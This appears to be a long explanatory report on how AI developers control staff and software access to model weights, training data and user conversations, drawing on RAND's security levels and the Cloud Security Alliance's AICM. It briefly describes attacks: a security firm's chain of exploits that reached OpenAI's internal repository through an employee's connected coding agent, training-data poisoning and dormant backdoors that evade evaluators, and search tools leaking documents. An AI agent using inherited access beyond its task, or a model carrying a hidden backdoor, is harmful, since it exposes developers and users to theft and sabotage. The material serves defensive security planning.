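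Access reviews catch what this procedure misses, but slowly. If people change teams evenly through the year and the developer reviews access once a year, a leftover permission lasts six months on average and twelve at most. Quarterly reviews, which the Cloud Security Alliance gives as an example, cut the average to six weeks and the maximum to three months. Reviews also depend on managers paying attention, and a manager who has to confirm 400 permissions by Friday will probably confirm them all. By contrast, Ruth's 90-day grant would end in July even if nobody noticed it, unless her old manager renewed it out of habit.

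When an employee leaves, disabling their password isn't enough. The Cloud Security Alliance also lists API keys, cloud roles, accounts with outside services and open sessions to revoke, and tells model providers to invalidate any of the person's credentials that remain in automated build systems. The employee may also have used a personal key to run a nightly job that copies checkpoints. Deleting the key would break the job, so colleagues may be tempted to leave it active, which would let anyone with a copy keep using the employee's access. Someone has to move the job to a service account with a new owner before the employee's last day.

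A dispute at OpenAI includes an alleged example of leftover access. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account of why OpenAI had fired them from its safety teams the week before. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked IT to remove this access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

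OpenAI disputes the researchers' broader account, saying an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). If Wang's version is right, though, an expiry date on the delegated access would have protected both her and the executive, whether or not IT answered her request.

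### Keeping training data and production models apart

Under IAM-09, the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to ensure that no individual has access to both raw training data and production models. This is the strictest separation in the access controls. A sensible reading is that nobody who can open the raw data may also copy, alter or deploy the production weights. The guidance on IAM-04 refers to trained model weights, and it would be absurd to bar people with access to raw data from chatting with the company's product.

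The rule makes sabotage and theft harder. Someone who poisons a model's training data can't also push the model into production, so at least one other person has a chance to stop it. A thief can't take both the weights and the data. The weights alone are enough to run the current model, but having the data too would help the thief train its successor.

The value of separating roles as a defence against sabotage depends on whether the second person could notice it. A well-made backdoor stays dormant in normal testing, so an evaluator who never sees the training data might approve the model in good faith. Strict separation can also hinder an investigation, because tracing a model's strange behaviour to its cause often means examining the model and its data together. To address this, a developer can have a data engineer and a model engineer investigate jointly, each with their own access.

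An automated training job breaks the rule because it has to read the data and write the weights, so the account that runs it needs access to both. As written, the audit step covers only individuals, but a researcher who can change the job's code can make it copy either one. To keep access to data and weights separate, the developer has to make sure that nobody can log in as that account and that it runs only code a second person has reviewed.

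Small teams may be unable to comply with role separation. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for separate roles for bringing in data, developing models and deploying them. Assigning two people to each role, so that work continues when someone is ill, takes six people. The systems also need administrators, and giving one administrator full rights to everything would undo the separation. A startup with five engineers would have to hire people mainly to satisfy the rule.

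Such a team can separate duties by release instead. Any engineer may work on data or deploy models, but whoever changed the data for a release can't approve that release for production. Two people are enough, and software can enforce the rule by comparing the names on the data changes with the name on the approval. This prevents anyone from sabotaging a release alone. It doesn't protect against theft, because everyone can still read everything, so the team also needs good logs, preferably reviewed by an outsider. The team should also record the departure from policy under GRC-04, the AICM's control on exceptions, with a justification and an end date. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, so an honest exception should count for more than a table of separate roles that the same two people take turns filling.

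### Should seniority decide who can reach the weights?

The auditing guidance for HRS-12 gives an example of an access-role mapping in which only senior data scientists can access production weights, and only after completing an annual security refresher. The refresher requirement is sensible, but a developer that copied this policy would be granting access by rank, which contradicts the same document's advice under IAM-05 to assign privileges strictly according to job responsibilities.

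Seniority is a poor guide to who needs access. A junior infrastructure engineer who deploys models has to handle model files, while a chief scientist may not have opened one in years. If access comes with a title, each promotion adds someone to the access list without adding a task that requires it, and the list keeps growing because people tend to keep their rank. Senior staff are also attractive targets for outsiders because their accounts usually open many other systems.

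Basing access on seniority has some merit, because a company has had more time to judge long-serving staff and limiting access to one grade keeps the group small. But these are better reasons for making senior people approvers. The AICM comes closer to this in its auditing guidance for IAM-17, which covers changes to a model's outputs and has senior engineers or governance staff authorise them. For weights, a developer could require a certain length of service from people whose role already needs access, but length of service shouldn't be a sufficient reason to grant it.

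### Service accounts, AI agents and search tools

Many of the identities in a developer's systems belong to software, including service accounts, which are logins for programs such as the training job above. The Cloud Security Alliance applies the same separation rules to service accounts and API keys as to people. Service accounts are easier to forget than staff accounts because the personnel system, which can trigger a review when someone resigns or changes teams, doesn't cover them. Giving each service account a named owner solves part of this problem, provided that the owner's departure triggers a transfer of the account.

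AI agents are harder to place on a map, because they act for whoever is using them. There are two tempting ways to set their permissions, and both are wrong. If an agent uses only its own account, then every employee who can talk to it gains whatever that account can reach. If it simply inherits the user's permissions, it can reach everything the user can, including files that have nothing to do with the task. A better rule is to take the overlap:

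agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task requires

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a data loader. The researcher can read five repositories and sample the training data, and the agent's account can read and edit any repository but can't open datasets. The fix requires one repository, so the agent should get access to that repository and nothing else, and someone should review its changes before they take effect. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends part of this under IAM-16, where an agent's access derives from the user's credentials and stays within the user's need to know.

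A break-in at OpenAI shows the risk of inherited access. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached its internal shared code repository in under 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then entered the repository through one employee's connected environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed a single harmless code change and stopped, without reading the source code. They noted that employees can also connect Slack and email to these tools, so a stolen account might have given access to those too.

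Plumb's article distinguishes between what an agent can read, what it can change and what it can merge into the official code. An access map should treat these as separate permissions. Requiring a person to approve every merge would limit sabotage through a stolen account, but not theft, which requires only read access. Connections that expire at the end of a task would help with both.

Internal search tools raise a similar problem. To answer questions quickly, such a tool usually indexes a company's documents in advance, using one account that can read them all. It then has to filter every answer by what the person asking may see. If the filter fails or uses outdated permissions, the tool reveals documents that the person couldn't have opened directly. Even a working filter lets through documents that someone left open by mistake. If, as alleged, Abdulrahman Alfozan used a staff AI tool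 to find documents about executives' travel, the tool may have exceeded his permissions, or his permissions may already have covered those documents. Repairing the tool would not correct permissions that were too broad.

IAM-18, an AICM control for agents, requires organisations to restrict agents to the tools and plugins they need for the activity at hand. But its audit steps for model providers cover the handling of users' identities and data, not what an agent can reach. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that the provider maps user identities securely during training, collects consent before training on identifiable inputs, prevents models from exposing the identities of users who have withdrawn, and can remove those users' records when it retrains.

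This looks like an editing error. The controls may have been renumbered between versions, since Open Security Architecture's list for version 1.0.3 ends at IAM-19 and version 1.1 ends at IAM-18. An auditor who followed the steps literally could pass a provider whose agents have access to everything. The implementation guidance for IAM-18 is on topic and would serve auditors better. It calls for an inventory of agents' tools, sorted by risk and sensitivity, and for access controls on the agent, its user or both.

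### The case against need-to-know rules

Need-to-know rules slow research even when they work as intended. Researchers often can't predict what will be relevant, and a shared repository lets them look. AsiaOne reported that some of the OpenAI staff who raised security concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Management may have misjudged the balance, but restricting access does cause the delay it wanted to avoid.

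The total delay depends mostly on how fast approvals are. Suppose 200 researchers each request new access once a month and wait two working days. That is 400 working days of waiting a month, equivalent to 20 full-time researchers if they can do nothing else in the meantime. If approval takes fifteen minutes, the total falls to 50 hours, or about six working days. A developer can achieve most of this reduction by approving routine requests automatically, with short expiry dates, and reserving human review for requests involving weights and personal data. Researchers who can query a model without access to its files also need to request less.

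A more serious objection is that restricting access can hide information from safety staff, a harm that faster approvals don't reduce. The managers who decide what safety staff need to know may themselves have something to hide. Evaluators and whistleblowers can report only what they have seen, so narrower access leaves fewer people who could report a problem.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. In 2024, the company fired two other researchers over alleged leaks.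 One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

Korbak and colleagues reply in their letter that outside collaboration was part of their jobs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. The letter describes internal policies for that investigation as "being developed in real time". Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three warn that their colleagues are now afraid to speak up or work with outsiders. OpenAI insists that the policies were clear, but when it confirmed the dismissals, it had not disclosed what information had been shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

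The letter objects to unclear rules more than to strict ones, and asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. The access map could do this with a row for outside evaluators, stating what staff may send them and who approves it. That row would have told the researchers what was allowed and let OpenAI identify the rule they broke. The Cloud Security Alliance already has auditors check for procedures on sharing model internals securely with external researchers.

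Developers can also give safety staff a broad role, with permission to read evaluation results, incident reports and training records across all projects, but not to copy weights. Someone outside the team under examination should approve any request for more access. This answers much of the objection, though it makes safety staff more valuable targets for spies and increases the damage that a dishonest one could do. That risk seems acceptable for evaluation results and incident reports, because a rival gains little from them and the company may miss a serious danger if too few people read them. A strict rule on weights hinders safety staff less, because they can usually test a model without holding its files.

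Outside assessors provide another check only if they have enough access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators employee-level access. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise. The promised standard was always vague, since an infrastructure engineer and a labelling contractor see very different systems and data. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing what its role map allows the assessors to access.

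## What further limits apply to staff who work with model weights?

An access map determines which employees may work with model weights, but those employees can still copy them. Developers can also limit what authorised staff can do, for example by letting them use the weights without reading the files. The fullest public account of these limits is still RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

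### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale and reprint the attackers' resources, which range from one person with $1,000 and several days to a thousand experts with $1 billion and several years. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands concerning staff |
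|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Simple access roles, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, a check on all copies, hardware keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few authorised people, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on outgoing data, integrity tests, closer monitoring of people with direct access |
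| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone, personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material |

RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer at SL2 may therefore be well defended against outsiders but have little defense against an employee like Linwei Ding. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Many of the measures also overlap, since a hacker with an employee's stolen login can do whatever that employee can.

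The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. It offered its lists of measures as guidance for security teams, not as a certification standard.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

At SL2 the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers as long as every copy has the same protections. A thief needs only the least protected copy, so at SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make more copies themselves.

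RAND also capped the number of people with access at SL3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Nobody keeps access permanently, and people with access go through extensive screening every six months.

Limiting the number of authorised people reduces the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1% chance of becoming a thief over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 63% among 100 people and 18% among 20. If theft requires two dishonest people, the chance that the group contains at least two is 26% for 100 people and 1.7% for 20. Real colleagues aren't independent, since a spy who recruits one may get an introduction to another, so the true benefit is smaller. Even so, cutting the headcount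 and requiring a second person work much better together than either does alone.

RAND's experts had one of their sharpest disagreements over how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND proposed improving the interfaces to make access less dangerous. That seems sensible, because a hundred people who can only query a model pose less risk than ten who can download it.

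### Using weights without reading them

Under SL3 even authorised users can't open the weight files freely. RAND described three ways for them to work instead.

The first is a set of functions that security staff have reviewed. In the simplest case, a researcher sends text and gets text back. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, needs more than this. RAND suggested two functions for it. One runs the model forwards and returns the results of its final layer. The other runs it backwards, taking gradients (numbers showing how a change would affect the error) for the final layer and returning gradients for the inputs. The researcher gets the signals needed for training without receiving the weights.

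Reviewing these functions is harder than it seems because a function that reveals little in one call can reveal much more over many. Someone could repeatedly call a function that returns one weight on request until they had all the weights, so reviewers have to consider what a function would reveal over a billion calls.

The second way lets researchers run any code inside a secure environment that lets very little data out. The third is an isolated room, where staff can do anything with the weights because the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. People can leave only with what they remember or write down, which is far too little to reconstruct a large model. Such rooms are expensive, and electronic devices become harder to keep out as they get smaller.

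RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows fit none of these. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, require full access to the weights. Interpretability researchers are therefore an exception to the general rule that safety staff can work without the weight files. A developer that restricts access before rebuilding these researchers' tools will stop some of its safety work.

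SL4 adds confidential computing to guard against administrators, who could otherwise read anything on the machines they control. A sealed part of the hardware holds the decryption key and runs only code that the developer has approved. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answer. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, though in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical attacks.

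### Second approvals and hardware keys

Two-person authorisation means a system blocks a sensitive action until someone other than the requester approves it. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a model to a new data centre submits a request, and the approvers check the destination and the reason. If they approve, the system makes the copy and records the names of the requester and approvers. For full copies of the weights, RAND called for several approvers, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and a fixed number of copies per approval.

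The same rule has to cover the code that guards the weights, or an engineer could remove the check. RAND asked for at least two people to approve changes to that code, with no "force" option and no way to reach the files by bypassing it. SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect. Without the wait, an intruder who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change and approve it overnight.

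Two-person authorisation depends on the second person checking each request carefully. Approvers can approve requests without checking them, as managers do in access reviews, and a thief can then get approval from a busy colleague without needing an accomplice. The rule therefore suits rare actions, such as copying a whole model, better than daily work.

A hardware key is a small device that proves its holder's identity. It stores a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a challenge from the real login system, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. At SL2, staff must use the key for every sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after they last used it. Hardware keys don't stop their owners from misusing their own access, but they make it harder for an owner to blame a hacker afterwards, although people can lend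 their keys to colleagues.

### Caps on outgoing data

The size of a frontier model makes it possible to slow a theft down. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is that number divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

In the first case the copy is probably gone before anyone has read the alert, but in the second the security team has three months to notice.

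RAND suggested much tighter caps. At SL3, the environment where researchers run their own code might release no more than 1% of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 2.5 kilobits a second, and a full copy would take a century. At SL4, a cap of perhaps 5% a year would cover every connection to the machines holding the weights. The developer would enforce it in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more, so that an intruder who controls the software can't remove the cap.

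Individual quotas can still add up to an unsafe total. RAND gave the example of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a limit of 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave each year. That is 60% of a one-terabyte model, far above RAND's own figure of 1%. A developer that adopts quotas also needs a cap on the total.

A cap fails if the thief needs less than the full file, has more time or more helpers than the developer assumed, or finds a route that the cap doesn't cover. RAND therefore advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. On that assumption, the century becomes ten years and the 93 days become about nine. Caps also protect small models less well, since a thief could copy out a 50-gigabyte model in under five days at 1 megabit a second. RAND warned that caps may stop working if much smaller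 models become dangerous.

The experts had a "heated debate" about whether caps are practical. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The sceptics' objection has some merit for machines that serve customers. For a one-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 350 tokens of English. That is enough for seven simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each, and a commercial server would normally handle many more. Caps make much more sense for research machines and stored copies, where little data needs to leave.

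### Watching insiders and testing the limits

An insider threat programme combines background checks, monitoring and ways for staff to report concerns. RAND cited a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy. But the finding doesn't measure how many honest employees also behave in ways that worry colleagues, so a developer should investigate a report before concluding that the employee did anything wrong.

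RAND also recommended telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, since expecting to be caught may deter thieves. Another measure is a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, which triggers an alert if anyone accesses it. Many experts thought honeypots ineffective, and a careful insider who copies only files from their normal work would never trigger one.

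Outside testing gives better evidence of whether the defences work. At RAND's security level 3 (SL3), the developer hires an elite team to try to reach the weights, and gives it employee credentials and the system's design and code. RAND recommended at least two independent layers of defence, with testers attacking each one separately. If any layer fails, the developer should treat the whole system as having failed, even if another layer would have stopped the theft. At SL4, the developer also places software beside the weights that continually tries to send copies of itself to the internet, and any copy that arrives shows that the weights are not fully isolated.

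### What four developers say about their own staff

Two of the largest developers report that they already use several of these limits. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 28 May 2026) describes encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to these weights, and OpenAI limits how often they can do so. It also screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what running models can send out. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation and bandwidth controls on outgoing data among its security enhancements. It aimed these at non-state attackers and expected its first implementation to be imperfect.

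These are the companies' own descriptions, and they lack the numbers an outsider would need to compare them with RAND's levels. OpenAI doesn't state in its framework how many people have access, what the rate limit is or which actions need a second approval. It also says that it "may" log grants of interface access, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

In October 2024, Anthropic set out non-binding plans to end permanent high-level access to weights. Staff would instead get temporary access after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that don't expose the weights directly. Anthropic said many of its planned security measures were already in place but didn't specify which.

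Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security recommendations on a model's capabilities. For models that could substantially help people carry out severe cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams and background checks. Level 3, which Google recommends once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, adds measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its specific measures, and can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches competitors' security for similar models.

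Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to disclosing, in a report on each frontier release, an overview of how it protects weights against external and internal threats. Meta may redact trade secrets but has promised to explain its reasons where it safely can. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework in April, along with the first such report, on a model called Muse Spark.

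Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders it didn't promise to stop. Its ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of protections for models above a certain level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. Previously, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to cover insiders.

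The exclusion may no longer apply. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has updated it three times since. Its public summaries of those changes don't mention insiders, whereas Anthropic at least stated the exclusion openly in its 2025 footnote. OpenAI names no excluded group in its framework, but that isn't a promise to stop every insider.

Google's reasoning has a different gap, which concerns insiders. The company argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have few resources, and so are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as the attackers in RAND's third class. This is plausible for outsiders, but that class also includes insiders, who already have access despite having far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. Google's extra insider measures address part of the problem, and the company says its actual security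 often exceeds its recommendations. It also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against insiders who might misuse a model's dangerous capabilities, but background checks reveal little about someone whom a foreign government approaches two years after they are hired.

### Methods and know-how

All these limits rely on weights being large and kept in a few places, whereas the description of a training method can be tiny. One of RAND's examples of a capped connection allows 400 kilobytes an hour, which is enough to send a 500-byte description of a new technique in about five seconds.

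Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed this problem in RAND's second report, published in July 2026. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole methods two years ahead of its own would need only an eighth of the computing power. The thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit, so the danger comes mostly from other developers and from states.

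Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They define five insight security levels that build on the levels for weights:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, where insiders again enter the scheme, the company defines formal compartments with lists of members. It also bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research.
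- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that no single employee can collect a complete set of methods. Staff must report certain relationships and take mandatory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice something odd.
- At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Remote work on protected methods ends, and some staff may have to live on site.

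These rules disrupt daily work far more than a locked-down weight server does. Most researchers can do without the weight files, but they make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which compartments are designed to prevent. The experts consulted for the report generally agreed that strong protection was necessary against capable states but very burdensome. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a given company.

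A developer can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Something like this is probably sensible for most developers. Strict compartments would also hide work from safety staff, as other need-to-know rules can, and many methods lose their value within months as other researchers discover them independently.

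The hardest case is an employee who leaves. A structured exit interview can remind them what they agreed to keep secret, but they will still know which experiments worked.

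## How should staff handle training data, prompts and output logs?

Staff have to read the text to rate a chatbot's answer, check a training example or investigate abuse, whereas most can use model weights without reading the files. RAND's main limits on weights therefore don't work well for training data, prompts and output logs. A reviewer who reads 200 conversations a day, at five kilobytes each, receives only one megabyte. A data cap low enough to block that would stop the reviewer from working, and even one leaked conversation can do serious harm.

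Staff have to read some of this text, so the rules must limit which records each person sees, how much those records reveal and how long they are kept.

### One conversation, from prompt to deletion

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint about her manager. She pastes in an email thread that includes a patient's name, a colleague's phone number and the password for the ward's rota system. She has let the developer use her chats to improve its models, but the patient and the colleague never agreed to this.

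The developer should label each conversation when storing it. The label might read "consumer account, model improvement allowed, health information, delete by 1 March". Software can take the first two items from the user's account settings and guess the third by scanning the text. The label must stay attached to every copy, because a program that receives only the text can't tell whether the user opted out. OpenAI, for example, doesn't use business customers' content to improve its models by default, so a reviewer could see a company's contracts if their label were lost.

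Software then removes identifiers before most staff can see the record. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds eight kinds of sensitive text: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can mask the text it finds. OpenAI uses a tuned version in its own work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*. In the nurse's record, a reviewer would ideally see placeholders instead of the patient's name, phone number and password. The original still contains all three, so the developer should encrypt it and limit access to a much smaller group, such as abuse investigators.

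Suppose an evaluator is studying how the chatbot handles workplace disputes. Before he can open any conversations, the system should require a reason, preferably an approved project number. It should also give him a random sample of relevant conversations instead of a search box, which he could use to look for his ex-wife's employer.

The system records that Tom opened the conversation, when, and for which project. This access log should store the conversation's reference number but not its text, which would create another copy to protect. Someone also has to check the log for unusual activity. Opening 200 conversations in a day may be normal for Tom's job, but opening 12 from the same small town probably isn't.

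The safeguards are most likely to fail in Tom's notebook, a document that combines code, notes and results. Common notebook software saves displayed results in the file, so if Tom displays ten conversations to check his code and then saves the notebook, those conversations are saved with it. If he uploads the file to a shared repository, his colleagues can read them without giving a reason or leaving an entry in the access log.

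A rule against local copies is easier to follow if the tools prevent most copies by default. The notebook can run on the developer's servers, store only reference numbers, and clear displayed text whenever Tom saves. If he needs an example for a presentation, he should invent one. The Cloud Security Alliance's AICM covers part of this in its data security and privacy domain. DSP-15 requires the data owner's authorisation before anyone copies production data into another environment, and under DSP-08 auditors check that providers delete temporary files within a documented period.

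Finally, the developer deletes the conversation and all its copies. OpenAI says it deletes chats within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. The exception for de-identified chats matters because, if the filter missed the patient's name, a copy containing it could remain after the nurse's deletion request, and the company might have no way to find it. Giving de-identified copies an expiry date would limit how long the name is kept.

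Deletion is harder still if a model has been trained on the conversation. The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to keep records of every model that may contain a given person's data, and to remove the data from trained models where technically feasible. Removal often requires retraining the model, so the conversation has to be labeled correctly before training starts.

### Why removing names may not make a conversation anonymous

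In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers, replacing each username with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. AOL dismissed two employees over the release, and its chief technology officer resigned.

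People usually reveal more in chatbot conversations than in searches. Suppose the nurse lives in a town of 20,000 people, 200 of them nurses. If she mentions working nights on a children's ward, perhaps ten people fit. If she also mentions returning from maternity leave in the spring, probably only one does. Her manager would need fewer details to recognise her. None of these details is a name, address or number, so even a filter that catches every identifier could leave them all in.

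OpenAI (2026) says its Privacy Filter model often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Evaluators need that context, since Tom can't judge advice about a ward dispute if the filter has removed the ward and the dispute. The filter may miss uncommon names, initials, unfamiliar password formats and secrets split across other text, and it may work less well in languages other than English. If a million conversations each contained one identifier, a filter that caught 99% of identifiers would still miss 10,000. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

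AI has also made people easier to identify. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 Reddit comments and asked it to infer facts about the people who wrote them, such as their location, income and sex. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In 2006 a reporter had to spend hours identifying one user, but a dishonest employee could now have a model go through thousands of conversations.

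De-identified conversations therefore still need access controls and expiry dates. The safest option, where the research question allows it, is for no one to read them. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations and sorts them into groups, and analysts see only the descriptions of sufficiently large groups. Tom could use such a system to learn that many nurses ask for help with complaints, but he would still have to read some conversations to find out whether the chatbot's advice was good.

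### Who reads users' conversations

OpenAI publishes a fairly specific rule. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers may read users' content for four purposes:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who has contacted the company, or to fix problems with the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out

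OpenAI says that it monitors and logs all such access, and that authorised staff must first complete security and privacy training. Opting out of model improvement doesn't prevent access for the other three purposes. OpenAI also advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want someone to review.

The "limited number" is larger than many users might expect. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the answers. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users knew anyone was reading them.

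Some reviewers also saw, above the prompt, a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user. It sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary may have been included because reviewers can't rate a personalised answer without seeing the information the model had. But it undoes much of the benefit of hiding the username, because a conversation that fits a thousand people may fit only one when combined with a summary of earlier ones. Showing the summary only for tasks that depend on it would reduce the problem.

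Cox had seen internal documents and real prompts, so at least one person had evidently shown or given users' conversations to a journalist, whatever OpenAI's access logs recorded. The source may have acted in the public interest, but someone who wanted to sell the conversations could disclose them in the same way.

When Cox asked where OpenAI told users about human review, the company didn't answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The help page discloses such access, so the dispute is likely to depend on whether users could reasonably have been expected to find the page.

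Other developers use human reviewers too. Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it does so for users who have turned on the setting that allows training on their chats, and that it removes account identifiers first. When it introduced that setting in August 2025, it said it would keep those users' chats for up to five years and everyone else's for 30 days. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Its 2025 privacy notice said that reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years, separated from the account, even if the user deleted their activity.

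These policies are hard to compare because the companies don't publish how many people read conversations, how many conversations they read, or how often staff are found breaking the rules. Yearly counts of each would give users much more information than the words "limited" and "some", without revealing any user's data.

### What European law asks of individual staff

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places a duty on people who handle personal data as well as their employers. Under Article 29, anyone who works under the authority of a controller or processor and has access to personal data may process it only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. For ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI would normally be the controller,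 and a company that supplies reviewers would be a processor.

Consulting data counts as processing, so a reviewer who opens a celebrity's chat out of curiosity has broken the rule even if they copy nothing and tell nobody. Under European regulators' guidance, an employee who uses personal data for their own purposes also becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's legal responsibilities.

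Article 32 requires employers to take steps to ensure that staff follow instructions, and Article 28 requires a processor to bind its authorised staff to confidentiality. A company that breaks either article can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show that staff followed its instructions, an employer has to give instructions specific enough to check against an access log, such as "read this sample for project 12 and rate the answers".

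Removing names doesn't necessarily end these duties. The regulation treats data as personal if someone could identify the individual by means they are reasonably likely to use, including by combining the data with other information. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that a controller's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data and depends on whether the controller itself can identify them. As Constantin points out, the duty therefore doesn't depend on whether a contractor in North America could work out who wrote a prompt. OpenAI can link a prompt to an account when it collects the prompt, so it has to inform the user then.

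### When a court orders a developer to keep its logs

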